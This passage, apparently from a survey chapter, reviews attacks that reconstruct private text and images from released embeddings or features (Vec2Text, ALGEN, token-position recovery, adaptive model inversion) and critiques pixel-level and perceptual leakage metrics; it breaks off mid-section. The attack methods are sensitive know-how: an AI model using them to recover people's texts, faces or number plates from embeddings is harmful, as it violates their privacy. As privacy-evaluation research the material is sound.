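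Search is awkward for text because an attacker can't change a word slightly, as they can a pixel. Song and Raghunathan let each position hold a weighted mixture of all the words in the vocabulary, adjusted the weights, and then picked the word with the largest weight in each position. This reached an F1 of 56.7% on a fairly simple embedding model, but only 0.87% on BERT, a deeper language model. They then learned a simple map from BERT's output back to the average of the input words' vectors and searched for words that fit that average, which raised the score to 49.7%. A trained decoder that didn't use the encoder's weights reached 59.8%. With the direct search, an attacker with full access to the encoder did far worse than one who could only query it, because that search made poor use of the access.

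Three years later, in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023) tried to recover whole passages with the words in the right order. Their attack, Vec2Text, starts with a decoder's guess. It embeds the guess and gives that embedding, the target embedding and the difference between them to a second network, which proposes a corrected text. It then repeats the process many times, embedding each new text in turn. The strongest version also uses beam search, which keeps several candidate texts at each step and continues with those whose embeddings are closest to the target. Vec2Text therefore combines a decoder with a search, and the attacker needs to query the embedding model but doesn't need its weights.

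The table gives results on 32-token passages from Wikipedia, embedded with the GTR-base model. A token is a word or part of a word.

| Attack | Word overlap (F1, %) | Exact matches (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Song and Raghunathan's decoder | 51 | 0.0 |
| Vec2Text's first guess | 67 | 0.0 |
| 1 correction | 80 | 0.0 |
| 20 corrections | 96 | 40.2 |
| 50 corrections | 97 | 40.6 |
| 50 corrections with beam search | 99 | 92.0 |

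The older decoder returns words without an order, so it was bound to score zero in the last column, and the rise in F1 from 51% to 99% is the fairer comparison. On hospital notes into which other researchers had inserted fake patient names, the first guess contained the full name in 10.8% of cases, and the corrected text contained it in 89.2%. A hospital that had tested its embeddings with a one-shot decoder might reasonably have concluded that the leak was modest.

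Strong attacks can also be hard to reproduce. *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025) repeated the attack by Morris and colleagues and matched their result on GTR-base, with 94% exact matches. On passages embedded with an OpenAI model, however, it recovered only 4.8% exactly, compared with the 60.9% they had reported. An evaluator who had only the lower figure would have judged the same kind of embeddings very differently.

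In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (November 2026) applied Vec2Text to a newer OpenAI model, text-embedding-3-small. They used texts of 60 to 80 characters, at most five corrections and no beam search. Ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces, the attack recovered 47.4% of health-related instructions exactly and 24.5% of general ones. The health texts were prompts such as questions about symptoms, not patient records, and their repetitive wording may have made them easier to recover. Training took about 61 hours on five graphics cards, which a small company could afford.

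The same configuration recovered only 14.8% of the health instructions from GTR-base. Morris and colleagues had reached 92% on that model with other texts and a more thorough search. Elaasar and Lopes therefore warn against using their figures to rank embedding models by safety. The figures still show that the newer embeddings don't hide their text, and a more thorough search would probably recover more.

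Some recent attacks need much less preparation. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes ALGEN, which trains a text generator on public data and then uses a small leaked sample of text-embedding pairs to learn a linear map from the victim's embeddings to its own. A later method, Zero2Text, needs no leaked pairs or prior training. A language model proposes sentences, and the attacker queries the victim's embedding model to learn which ones come closest to the target embedding. These attacks make it harder to justify a defence that relies on attackers being unable to collect many pairs.

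### Shuffled image tokens

Recent research on vision transformers gives a clear example of a decoder with the wrong structure. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches, 196 in the version tested, and represents each patch as a list of numbers called a token. It adds a signal for the patch's position at the start, so the later layers don't depend on the order of the tokens. A device can therefore shuffle the tokens before sending them to a server, which will still return the right answer.

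Leggio, Rossolini and Biondi (2026), in *Position Matters*, began by attacking such features with a standard convolutional decoder. Its reconstructions had an average SSIM of 0.700 with the tokens in order and 0.246 after shuffling. Although the number of possible orders exceeds $10^{365}$, an attacker doesn't have to guess the whole order at once if each token reveals its original position. NeuraCrypt's shuffling had failed for this reason five years earlier.

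Leggio and colleagues trained a small transformer to assign each token to one of the 196 positions. Their attack puts every token in its predicted position, uses another network to fill any gaps, and passes the result to the ordinary decoder. At many split points, the reconstructions were nearly as good as those from the unshuffled features. A linear position classifier was almost perfect on early layers but much worse on deep ones, while the transformer remained accurate. Someone who tried only the linear classifier would have concluded that the deep layers conceal position.

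Dropping or merging tokens protects better than shuffling them because it removes part of the representation. But when Leggio and colleagues tested a model pretrained to fill in missing patches, SSIM stayed above 0.5 at every split point.

They also proposed a defence that removes the position signals from the device's part of the network and retrains that part, one layer at a time, so that the server's answers change little. They retrained every stage of their attack on the defended features, as an evaluator should, and SSIM stayed below 0.4 on shuffled tokens from the standard classifier. This is a decent result, but the attack still depends on recovering positions. The defence has not yet been shown to withstand an attack designed for features without position signals, such as one that fits patches together by their contents or trains a decoder that accepts tokens in any order.

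### Defences that disrupt the search

Search attacks have a similar problem, because a defence can make the search fail without removing the information the attacker wants. The best recent evidence comes from *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (Smith, Torp and Breuer, 2026), which concerns training images recovered from classifiers rather than inputs recovered from released features. The size of the effect may be different for released features, but testers can still make the mistake of treating a failed search as evidence that the information is gone.

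The attacker has the weights of a classifier that recognises people and wants a recognisable picture of someone in its training set. The standard attack adjusts the input of a face generator until the classifier assigns the generated face to that person. A separate classifier then checks whether the face matches that person. Smith and colleagues kept the same generator and target, but raised the learning rate (which controls the size of each adjustment) tenfold and changed the loss (the quantity the attack minimises).

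A little calculus explains one of the new losses. Let $p_c$ be the probability that the classifier gives to the target person, $o_c$ the raw score behind it, and $q_c$ the value that the loss pushes $p_c$ towards. For losses of the cross-entropy type,

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial o_c} = p_c - q_c .$$

With ordinary cross-entropy, $q_c = 1$, so this signal fades as the classifier becomes confident, even if the reconstructed face is still poor. Smith and colleagues also tried setting $q_c$ to about 1.05. A probability can't exceed 1, so the signal never disappears and the search can continue to improve the face. They took the idea from the NegLS defence, which suppresses the signals that the standard attack follows.

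The table gives the share of attacks on FaceScrub, a collection of celebrity faces, that were successful according to the separate classifier. The adapted column gives the best result from the standard attack and two adapted ones.

| Target model | Standard attack | Best after adapting | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.823 | 0.969 | 1.18× |
| BiDO | 0.754 | 0.876 | 1.16× |
| Trap-MID | 0.401 | 0.873 | 2.18× |
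| NegLS | 0.105 | 0.692 | 6.59× |
| AT-AT | 0.058 | 0.058 | none |

Measured leakage rose by 1.16 to 6.59 times in all the models tested except AT-AT. AT-AT is not a practical defence, because it is designed to make the classifier easier to fool with small changes to an image.

The comparison should include the undefended model because a better attack also raises its leakage. NegLS appeared to reduce successful reconstructions by 87% under the standard attack, but only by 29% under the adapted attacks. It gave some protection on these faces, but most of its apparent advantage came from disrupting one search procedure. On CelebA, a second set of faces, adapting the attack barely changed its result, from 0.340 to 0.359, so the same adjustments don't always reveal more leakage.

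Smith and colleagues also found that measured success depended on which classifier they used to score the faces. For one model trained to resist small malicious changes to images, success rose from 0.430 to 0.901 when they scored the same faces with a different classifier.

### Retraining, varying and scaling the attack

*How Breakable Is Privacy* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) observes that there is no established criterion for how difficult an inversion attack is in split inference. An evaluator therefore can't certify that an attacker is strong enough, but can make a weak attacker a much less plausible explanation for a failed attack.

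At a minimum, the evaluator should finish the defence, freeze the encoder, and train an attacker from scratch on features produced exactly as the device will release them, including any noise or shuffling. The evaluator should retune the learning rate, loss and training time for each defence, because settings that work on unprotected features may work poorly on protected ones. It also helps to run the same attacker on unprotected features to check that it works at all.

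The evaluator should next try attacks that fail for different reasons. If the attacker may know the weights, the evaluator should run a search as well as a decoder and a generative attack. Three convolutional decoders of slightly different sizes are a poor substitute, since shuffling would defeat them all. The evaluator should also design an attack against the defence's specific mechanism, as Leggio and colleagues did for shuffling. To keep luck from skewing the result, the evaluator should choose the strongest attack on one set of inputs and measure its error on another.

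A single error measurement also doesn't show whether more training pairs or a larger decoder would improve the attack. Plotting the error for attackers trained on, say, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 pairs, with decoders of several sizes, is more informative. If the error is still falling at the largest settings, the lowest measured error is a poor estimate of what an attacker with more pairs or a larger decoder could achieve. If it has levelled off, the remaining error is less likely to be due to a shortage of pairs or a slightly undersized decoder.

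In a small example from Ren and colleagues, using the deep ResNet-50 features, FIA-Flow's PSNR rose from 19.01 dB with 128 pairs to 19.45 dB with 256, 20.04 dB with 1,024 and 20.31 dB with 4,096. Each doubling of the data added about 0.44 dB at first and 0.14 dB at the end, so more pairs would probably add little. The classifier recognised 27.7%, 31.1%, 27.7% and 36.8% of the reconstructions at those four sizes. This irregularity is a good reason to repeat each training run with different random starting values before reading much into the shape of a curve.

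The nearly flat PSNR curve would have been a bad reason to stop improving the attack. When Ren and colleagues ran five refinement steps instead of one, PSNR fell to 19.61 dB, but the share of reconstructions in which the vision-language model identified the same main object as in the original rose from 18.0% to 37.3%. The attacker used the same trained model and no new pairs.

In the three-part formula, more training pairs reduce only the error from too little data. A larger decoder reduces the error from limited model size, but a decoder family with the wrong structure may need to be impractically large before it helps. Neither change necessarily improves the optimisation, so the curve can level off well above the best-attack error. In Vec2Text, exact matches rose only from 40.2% to 40.6% when corrections increased from 20 to 50, but adding beam search more than doubled them.

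Encryption is the extreme case. Suppose an encoder encrypts each image with a standard cipher and a fixed secret key. No decoder of practical size will learn to reverse it from any practical number of pairs, so every curve will stay flat at the error of the prior-only guess. Yet the best-attack error is zero, because it allows for every possible function, including decryption with the key, which recovers each image perfectly. The flat curves are good evidence that an attacker can't learn the inverse from examples, but the encoding provides no protection against someone who obtains the key.

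## What pixel-level error measures and what it misses

Even with a strong attacker, a pixel-level score can be misleading, because MSE and PSNR compare images pixel by pixel and weight every pixel equally. Private information that covers few pixels therefore has little effect on the score, and an error that leaves the image legible can change the score as much as one that makes it illegible.

### A number plate on one per cent of the pixels

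The car photograph discussed earlier showed that PSNR can put two leaks in the wrong order. A smaller version is easier to work through and can also serve to test other measures. Take a grey image of 100 by 100 pixels, with values from 0 for black to 1 for white, in which a number plate fills a strip of 5 by 20 pixels. Reconstruction A has the plate exactly right and a root-mean-square error of 0.2 on the other 9,900 pixels. Reconstruction B has the background exactly right and a plain mid-grey strip, with value 0.5, where the black-and-white plate should be. Every plate pixel in B is off by 0.5, so

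$$\mathrm{MSE}_A = 0.99 \times 0.2^2 = 0.0396, \qquad \mathrm{MSE}_B = 0.01 \times 0.5^2 = 0.0025 .$$

The PSNR is 14.0 dB for A and 26.0 dB for B. By this measure, B leaks much more than A, although only A reveals the plate.

Which error is larger depends on how much of the picture the plate fills. If the plate fills a fraction $p$, A's error is $0.04(1-p)$ and B's is $0.25p$. B's error is larger only when $p$ exceeds about 14%, which would require the camera to be very close to the car.

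### SSIM, LPIPS and DreamSim

Researchers in image processing have known for decades that equal pixel error can look very unequal. Wang, Bovik and colleagues (2004), in *Image Quality Assessment*, proposed the structural similarity index, SSIM, which compares small windows of the two images instead of single pixels. For one window,

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(x,\hat{x}) = \frac{(2\mu_x\mu_{\hat{x}}+C_1)(2\sigma_{x\hat{x}}+C_2)}{(\mu_x^2+\mu_{\hat{x}}^2+C_1)(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_{\hat{x}}^2+C_2)} .$$

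Here $\mu$ is the average brightness in the window, $\sigma^2$ is the variance, and $\sigma_{x\hat{x}}$ is the covariance of the two windows. The factors containing $\mu$ compare brightness, and those containing $\sigma$ compare contrast and pattern. The small constants $C_1$ and $C_2$ keep the denominator away from zero when a window is nearly black or nearly uniform. Identical windows score 1, and a window compared with a copy whose light and dark areas are swapped can score below 0. The SSIM of an image is usually the plain average of the scores over windows of 11 by 11 pixels.

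Wang and colleagues showed how SSIM differs from MSE by altering a photograph of a boat in five ways, each with an MSE of 210, or a PSNR of 24.9 dB. SSIM was 0.99 after a uniform change of brightness, 0.92 after a change of contrast, 0.77 with scattered black and white dots, 0.71 after blurring and 0.69 after heavy JPEG compression. They explained that a simple adjustment almost restores the picture with altered contrast, while blurring and compression permanently destroy some detail. This matters for privacy because an attacker could make the same adjustment.

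SSIM still averages over the whole picture. In the number-plate example, a window touches the plate in at most 450 positions, about 5% of the total. Even if SSIM were zero in all of them, B would score about 0.95. A's score depends on the kind of error. If the background has random noise, and brightness within a typical window of the original varies by about 0.1, A scores roughly 0.35, so SSIM wrongly ranks B as closer to the original, as PSNR does. If the background is too bright, at 0.7 instead of 0.5, A ties with B at about 0.95. Wang and colleagues pointed out that an evaluator can give some regions more weight, but they used equal weights, and so do most privacy papers.

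The next step was to compare features instead of pixels. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, introduced LPIPS, short for learned perceptual image patch similarity. It runs both images through a trained image classifier and compares the results at several layers:

$$\mathrm{LPIPS}(x,\hat{x}) = \sum_l \frac{1}{H_l W_l}\sum_{h,w} \lVert w_l \odot (y^l_{hw}-\hat{y}^l_{hw})\rVert^2 .$$

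The vector $y^l_{hw}$ contains the features of $x$ at position $(h,w)$ in layer $l$, scaled to length one, and $\hat{y}^l_{hw}$ is the same for $\hat{x}$. The weights $w_l$ are learned from human judgements and set how much each feature counts. Identical images have a distance of 0, so a defender wants a high LPIPS.

The researchers showed people a 64 by 64 pixel patch and two distorted copies, and asked which copy was closer to the original. They collected about 484,000 judgements of this and a related kind. People agreed with one another 73.9% of the time. Squared pixel error agreed with them 63.2% of the time and SSIM 63.1%. The features of three ordinary classifiers, before any tuning on the judgements, reached 67.0% to 68.9%, a real but modest improvement. The researchers chose small patches partly so that the picture's meaning would not influence people's answers, so LPIPS mostly reflects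 low-level resemblance. It reacts more strongly to blur than SSIM does. It also averages over positions, so a small plate still has little effect on the score.

Fu, Tamir and colleagues (2023), in *DreamSim*, aimed at larger properties of a picture. They asked people to compare synthetic images that differed in pose, perspective, foreground colour or the number of objects. DreamSim turns each image into a single embedding $E$, using several vision models, and takes the cosine distance

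$$\mathrm{DreamSim}(x,\hat{x}) = 1 - \frac{E(x)\cdot E(\hat{x})}{\lVert E(x)\rVert\,\lVert E(\hat{x})\rVert} .$$

The measure was trained on about 20,000 image triplets with human judgements, according to *Not Every Image is Worth a Thousand Words* (2024), which uses it.

DreamSim distances match human judgments well on whether two pictures show the same scene. In *Generating metamers of human scene understanding* (2026), observers judged whether a generated image was the same as an original. A low DreamSim distance predicted their answers, but PSNR did not. However, two pictures of one street can look the same to an observer even if the cars have different number plates. A thesis on DreamSim, *Learning New Dimensions of Human Visual Similarity using Synthetic Data*, found that the metric concentrates on foreground objects and semantic content. *Benchmarking Image Similarity Metrics for Novel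 View Synthesis Applications* (2025) also reports that it penalises flaws in prominent objects more than flaws in the background. A number plate on a car at the edge of the picture might therefore hardly affect the distance.

Similarity is hard to measure because "similar" has no single meaning. Zhang, Isola and colleagues ask whether a red circle is more like a red square or a blue circle. *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* (2026) lets the user name the aspect to compare, such as lighting, pose or background. An evaluator might one day use this approach to check whether two pictures show the same face or license plate, but someone would first have to test the measure on such private details.

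### Why the best guess is blurred

A skilled attacker may return the grey plate in reconstruction B. Suppose the features determine the background but contain no information about the plate, and the attacker knows only that each plate pixel is black (0) or white (1) with equal probability. A guess of $g$ has an expected squared error of $\tfrac12 g^2 + \tfrac12(1-g)^2$, which is smallest at $g = 0.5$, where it equals 0.25. An attacker who minimises MSE therefore returns a grey plate.

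An attacker who wants a believable picture instead guesses black or white for each pixel. Half of those guesses are wrong, each with a squared error of 1, so the error on the plate doubles to 0.5 and the PSNR of the whole image falls from 26.0 dB to 23.0 dB. The picture is sharper than the first despite its larger error, and neither attacker knows anything about the true plate. In a real photograph, the pixels of a plate depend on one another, and a good generative model would draw a legible plate with the wrong characters.

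The same thing happens to faces, hair and foliage. For a face, the conditional mean that minimises MSE is an average of many sharp faces in slightly different positions, so it is blurred even if the attacker uses the features perfectly.

Blau and Michaeli (2017), in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, proved that the conflict is general. They separate *distortion*, the average distance $\Delta$ between a reconstruction and its original, from *perceptual quality*, which depends on how closely the reconstructions as a group resemble real images. Write $p_x$ for the distribution of real images, $p_{\hat{x}}$ for that of the reconstructions, and $d$ for a measure of the difference between distributions. The best realism possible with an average distortion of at most $D$ is

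$$P(D) = \min_{\hat{x}\text{ computed from }z} d(p_x, p_{\hat{x}}) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[\Delta(x,\hat{x})] \le D .$$

This function never rises as $D$ grows, and it is convex under a mild condition on $d$. An attacker on the curve can gain realism only by accepting more distortion. The theorem covers every distortion measure, so replacing MSE with LPIPS or DreamSim doesn't remove the trade-off, although Blau and Michaeli found it weaker for measures that better capture an image's meaning.

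For squared error they also found how much realism can cost. Let $m = \mathbb{E}[x \mid z]$, and let the attacker draw $\hat{x}$ at random from the images that fit the features, each with its proper probability. Given $z$, the original and the reconstruction are then two independent draws with the same mean $m$, so

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 = \mathbb{E}\lVert x-m\rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}\lVert \hat{x}-m\rVert^2 = 2\,\mathbb{E}\lVert x-m\rVert^2 .$$

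The reconstructions have exactly the same distribution as real images, and their MSE is twice the minimum. Matching that distribution therefore never requires an MSE more than 3 dB above the minimum.

Blau and Michaeli compared 16 programs that enlarge small photographs. No program had both the lowest distortion and the most natural-looking results, whether they measured distortion by pixel error, SSIM or distance between network features. The programs with the most natural-looking results had a root-mean-square error nearly 1.4 times the lowest, close to the factor of $\sqrt{2}$ that random drawing would give. *An Overview of Rate-Distortion-Perception Theory* (2026) describes how the same reasoning extends to compression, which adds a limit on transmitted information to the other two quantities.

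An evaluator should therefore not dismiss a generative attacker because its PSNR is 2 or 3 dB below that of a plain decoder. The same effect probably explains why extra refinement steps in FIA-Flow, described in the previous section, lowered PSNR but made the main object easier to identify. To score such an attacker fairly on pixel error, the evaluator can run it $k$ times on the same features and average the output images. If the generator samples correctly from the images consistent with those features, the MSE of the average is $1+1/k$ times the minimum, so ten runs bring it within 10% of the minimum.

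A reconstruction can be sharp without revealing anything about the original image. For example, an attacker could ignore the features and return a random photograph from a large collection, which would have perfect perceptual quality.

### Two attackers on the same features

*TrustCLIP*, published in July 2026, reports a case in which the measures disagree. The defence puts a small network between CLIP's image encoder and whatever uses its features. The designers trained this network to keep the task accurate while increasing the error of a diffusion attacker, which uses the features to guide Stable Diffusion as it generates an image from noise. They also tested the defence against a convolutional decoder that they had not used in training. The table shows results on photographs of indoor and outdoor scenes.

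| Features | Attacker | PSNR (dB) | DreamSim distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | Diffusion | 13.58 | 0.21 |
| Undefended | Convolutional decoder | 14.40 | 0.36 |
| Defended | Diffusion | 10.62 | 0.80 |
| Defended | Convolutional decoder | 13.77 | 0.45 |

On the undefended features, the decoder is the stronger attacker by PSNR and the diffusion model is stronger by DreamSim, as expected from the trade-off. Part of the gap may come from image size, since the decoder's images are 224 pixels wide and the diffusion model's are 512.

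The decoder does better than the diffusion model on both measures when the features are defended. If the evaluator uses the best attack on each set of features, the defence raises the DreamSim distance from 0.21 to 0.45, not to 0.80. The designers interpret the decoder's result as a sign that the defence works against every kind of attacker. The result does show some protection, but the decoder's distance rose only from 0.36 to 0.45, so much of the apparent gain comes from the diffusion model failing.

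The choice of measure also changes which version of the defence looks better. The designers trained one version to increase pixel error alone and another to increase both pixel error and LPIPS, with the same weight on privacy. Under the diffusion attack, the first had a PSNR of 10.47 dB and a DreamSim distance of 0.56, and the second had 10.62 dB and 0.80. The second version therefore looks slightly worse than the first by PSNR but much better by DreamSim.

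The designers then built the defence into LLaVA-SP, a model that answers questions about images, and trained a separate diffusion attacker for each version. PSNR was 10.57 dB without the defence and 10.42 dB with it, while the DreamSim distance rose from 0.32 to 0.39. The drop in PSNR means about 3.5% more squared error and is far smaller than the standard deviation between images of 1.8 dB, so by PSNR alone the defence would seem to have almost no effect. The DreamSim distance, however, rose by nearly one standard deviation.

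That contrast comes from one configuration. The appendix to *TrustCLIP* lists four others in which both measures differ clearly from those of the same undefended model, with a PSNR of 8.35 to 8.53 dB and a DreamSim distance of 0.42 or 0.43. The appendix also pairs the PSNR of the first version of the scene defence, 10.47 dB, with the DreamSim distance of the second, 0.80, so the table above uses 10.62 dB instead. The DreamSim distance for undefended features is 0.21 in the main results but 0.34 in a separate comparison on 500 test images. Figures are comparable only within one set of results, because combining a baseline from one with a defended score from another could make the defence look much better or worse than it is.

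None of these distances measures whether the attacker recovered a person's identity. Reconstructions of celebrity photographs from the undefended features looked much like the originals, but a face-recognition model matched them to the right person only slightly better than chance.

### What people can recognise

SSIM, LPIPS and DreamSim were checked against people's opinions about image quality or similarity. In *Privacy Assessment on Reconstructed Images*, Sun, Gazagnadou and colleagues (2023) asked whether people can still recognise what a reconstruction shows, which is closer to a question about privacy. They reconstructed their images from training gradients, not from released features.

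They used five datasets: CIFAR-100, Caltech-101 and Imagenette for everyday objects, CelebA for faces and Stanford Dogs for breeds. For each dataset, they attacked 14 image classifiers that differed in architecture, training and defences. Five people judged every reconstruction, and the majority decided whether it was recognisable. For everyday objects, the annotators picked a category from up to 20 candidates or answered that none fitted. For faces and dogs, they compared each reconstruction with an original and decided whether both showed the same person or breed. Some of these pairs were deliberately mismatched to reduce bias in the answers.

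The researchers then ranked the 14 classifiers by how many of their reconstructions people recognised, and ranked them again by each automatic measure. They compared the rankings with Kendall's correlation. If $C$ pairs of classifiers come in the same order in both rankings and $D$ pairs come in opposite orders, then, without ties,

$$\tau = \frac{C-D}{C+D} .$$

The table gives the correlation with human judgement, with the sign adjusted so that higher is always better. A value of 1 means full agreement and 0 means no relation. The 14 classifiers form 91 pairs, so a correlation of 0.29 means that about 65% of the pairs are in the same order as in human judgement, and 0.56 means about 78%.

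| Dataset | PSNR | MSE | SSIM | LPIPS | FID | SemSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| Caltech-101 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.16 | 0.69 |
| Imagenette | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.70 |
| CelebA | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.69 |
| Stanford Dogs | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.59 |

Sun and colleagues emphasise the first row, where SSIM reaches only 0.29, LPIPS 0.40 and FID 0.56. FID, the Fréchet inception distance, compares the statistics of network features across all the reconstructions with those across all the originals. It does best on CIFAR-100 and worst on faces, where PSNR does much better. FID is also an odd choice for measuring privacy, because it doesn't depend on which reconstruction belongs to which original. An attacker who recovered every photograph perfectly and one who attached the same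 photographs to the wrong people would both get a perfect score of zero.

No existing measure is best on all five datasets, and LPIPS does better than PSNR on only two. Small differences in the table mean little, because two unrelated rankings of 14 items would often have a correlation of 0.3 or even 0.4 in either direction. The figures support the claim that all these measures are unreliable guides to what people recognise, but they don't support replacing PSNR with LPIPS as a general rule.

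The last column is the measure that Sun and colleagues propose, SemSim. They train a network $f_\theta$ on the human answers. Each training example combines an original $x$, a recognisable reconstruction $\hat{x}^+$ and an unrecognisable one $\hat{x}^-$, and the loss is

$$L = \max\{\,\mathrm{dist}(x,\hat{x}^+) - \mathrm{dist}(x,\hat{x}^-) + \alpha,\; 0\,\},$$

where $\mathrm{dist}$ is a distance between the network's features. The loss reaches zero once the unrecognisable picture is farther from the original than the recognisable one by at least the margin $\alpha$, which they set to 1. After training, the SemSim score of a new pair is the Euclidean distance between the features of the two images, so a low score suggests a leak.

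For each test, SemSim was trained on four of the five datasets and tested on the one left out. Its lead is convincing because it appears in every row of the results, on images from datasets the network had not seen. Three other attacks, DLG, CAFE and GradAttack, were tested only on CIFAR-100. There, SemSim's correlation was between 0.73 and 0.75, compared with 0.49 to 0.54 for PSNR. Training on just 50 original images, each with 14 reconstructions, was enough for SemSim to beat PSNR and FID.

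It is an open question whether SemSim would work as well on released features. Gradient attacks and feature decoders can leave different flaws in a picture, and Sun and colleagues expect SemSim to do worse on images very different from its training data. An evaluator who wants to use SemSim on features should collect at least a few hundred human answers on reconstructions from the attack being evaluated.

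"Recognisable" also has a narrow meaning here. Someone who correctly identifies a blurred shape as a chair has learned the object's category, which the owner may not mind. In their supplement, Sun and colleagues note that for a system that counts objects, the private fact might be the number of objects, so annotators would have to count them instead. They expect medical images to take more effort because the annotators need specialist knowledge.

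### Giving rare inputs more weight

MSE also ignores how the parts of an input vary together. Suppose an attacker reconstructs people's height and weight, which have standard deviations of 10 cm and 15 kg and a correlation of 0.6, so taller people tend to be heavier. A reconstruction that is 10 cm too tall and 15 kg too heavy has the same squared error as one that is 10 cm too tall and 15 kg too light, but the second describes a much less similar body.

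The Mahalanobis distance takes this into account by using the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the data:

$$d_\Sigma(x,\hat{x}) = \sqrt{(x-\hat{x})^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\hat{x})} .$$

It is 1.12 for the first reconstruction and 2.24 for the second. Malekzadeh and Gündüz (2024), in *Vicious Classifiers*, built a measure of reconstruction risk on it. In their setting, people run a classifier on their own device and send only its final scores. A dishonest server has trained the classifier so that those scores secretly carry a picture of the input. With $\mu$ for the mean of the data, the risk over $N$ test inputs is

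$$R = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{d_\Sigma(x_i,\mu)}{d_\Sigma(x_i,\hat{x}_i)} .$$

An attacker who always returns the average image has a risk of exactly 1, and better reconstructions raise the risk. For the same reconstruction distance, an unusual input adds more to the risk than a typical one. Malekzadeh and Gündüz argue that an unusual person is easier to identify, so an equally good reconstruction reveals more about them. Their argument seems right for identity but less so for other secrets, since a common illness can be as private as a rare one.

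A risk of 1 means the attack does no better than returning the average image, which makes results easier to compare across datasets. In one of their tests on CIFAR-10, the attack had a PSNR of 15.4 dB, which is hard to interpret by itself, but its risk of 1.009 shows that it barely beat the average image. PSNR was about 19 dB on both CIFAR-100 and CelebA, while the risk was 1.20 on CIFAR-100 and 1.24 on CelebA, consistent with the higher SSIM on CelebA's faces.

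A single nearly perfect reconstruction can dominate the measure's average because it makes the denominator tiny. The link between distance from the mean and rarity also assumes that the data follow a multivariate normal distribution, which photographs don't. And the formula doesn't account for which part of a picture matters. For faces, Malekzadeh and Gündüz suggest first cropping the image to the face and computing the risk only there.

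### When squared error is the right measure

MSE is popular partly for good reasons. Wang and colleagues, who argue for replacing it, grant that it is easy to calculate, has a clear physical meaning and is convenient to optimise. Its derivative with respect to each pixel is a multiple of the error at that pixel, so an attacker can easily train on it.

Squared error also makes results easier to prove. It underlies the results that the conditional mean is the best reconstruction, that an attack's error splits into the best attack's error plus the attack's own shortfall, and that realism adds at most 3 dB of error. Many of the bounds that hold for every attacker also rely on it. Comparable results are harder to obtain for a distance computed by a deep network, because its value depends on millions of trained weights.

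Those weights can also mislead an evaluator. Blau and Michaeli point out that networks like those behind LPIPS can give different images the same features. Unlike an MSE of zero, a learned distance of zero doesn't prove that the attacker recovered the input. A defense trained against LPIPS, like the one in *TrustCLIP*, may partly exploit peculiarities of the LPIPS network. The DreamSim distance also rose in *TrustCLIP*, which suggests that the gain didn't come only from exploiting those peculiarities.

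For many private records, squared error is close to what the owner cares about. If an attacker estimates people's heights with a root-mean-square error of 1 cm, the result is easy to interpret. If the error is 9 cm and heights in the population have a standard deviation of 10 cm, the attacker has learned very little. The evaluator should report the error for each quantity separately, because a combined MSE depends on the units. An error of 10 cm adds 100 to the sum of squared errors when height is in centimetres, but only 0.01 when it is in metres.

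Something similar works for images if the evaluator knows where the secret is. On the plate pixels alone, reconstruction A has an MSE of 0 and reconstruction B has an MSE of 0.25, which ranks the two leaks correctly. An attacker who had not seen the features would also get exactly 0.25 by painting the plate grey.

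## Measuring what can be recognised or inferred

Measuring error on the plate pixels alone works only if the evaluator knows where the plate is. Testing directly whether an attacker learns the secret is a more general approach. For number plates, the evaluator can ask people to read the reconstructed plates and count how many they get right. For a fact such as a person's age, the attacker may not need a picture, so the evaluator can train a classifier to predict it from the features. The results are easier to interpret than a PSNR, but features can pass one of these tests and fail the other.

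### Putting a name to a reconstructed face

*Assessing Privacy Risks from Feature Vector Reconstruction Attacks* (Wenger, Falzon and colleagues, 2022) tests public assurances from several face-recognition companies that a stolen database of feature vectors would reveal nothing sensitive. It checks whether an attacker who has a stolen vector, and can query the network that produced it, can identify the victim by name. The attacker reconstructs a face, submits it to a different recognition system, and picks the best match from the few photographs that come back. The attack fails if the right person is not among them, or if the attacker can't tell which one it is.

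To test the search for matches, the researchers enrolled 5,000 people in each of two commercial services, Microsoft Azure and Amazon Rekognition, and allowed up to five matches per reconstruction. They compared three trained decoders with Eigenfaces, a search method that adds blurred spots to a picture until its features match the stolen vector. Even with Eigenfaces, the services returned the right person in fewer than 5% of cases. Five names drawn at random would include the right one 0.1% of the time, so even a 1% success rate would be ten times chance.

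Wenger and colleagues tested the final choice by showing 200 people reconstructions with five candidate photographs each. The candidates came from recognition models that the researchers had trained themselves. With Eigenfaces, participants chose correctly 50% of the time on average, two and a half times the 20% expected from guessing. The researchers describe the risk as, at worst, four times the random baseline, based on the upper quartile of the results, 85%. An attacker using a commercial service needs both the service's match and the final choice to be correct. If people did equally well on the services' matches, the whole attack would identify fewer than 3% of victims.

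Participants felt confident in 92% and 94% of their answers about faces from two of the trained decoders, compared with 85% for Eigenfaces, although they identified the Eigenfaces pictures most often. The researchers suspect that the decoders' better-looking images made participants more confident.

Wenger and colleagues conclude that organisations should treat face vectors as personally identifiable information. That seems right, especially since an attacker with named photographs could compare vectors directly, without reconstructing any faces. Reconstruction is useful mainly to an attacker who has no such photographs but can use a service that has them.

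### Detectors and vision-language models as judges

User studies are slow and expensive. SemSim, the measure trained on human answers, is one substitute. Ren and colleagues instead scored FIA-Flow with existing vision models. Their Object Reconstruction Rate is the share of objects in the original that an object detector finds again in the reconstruction. Let $B_x$ be the set of boxes $b$ and labels $c$ that the detector finds in the original, and $B_{\hat{x}}$ the set it finds in the reconstruction. Then

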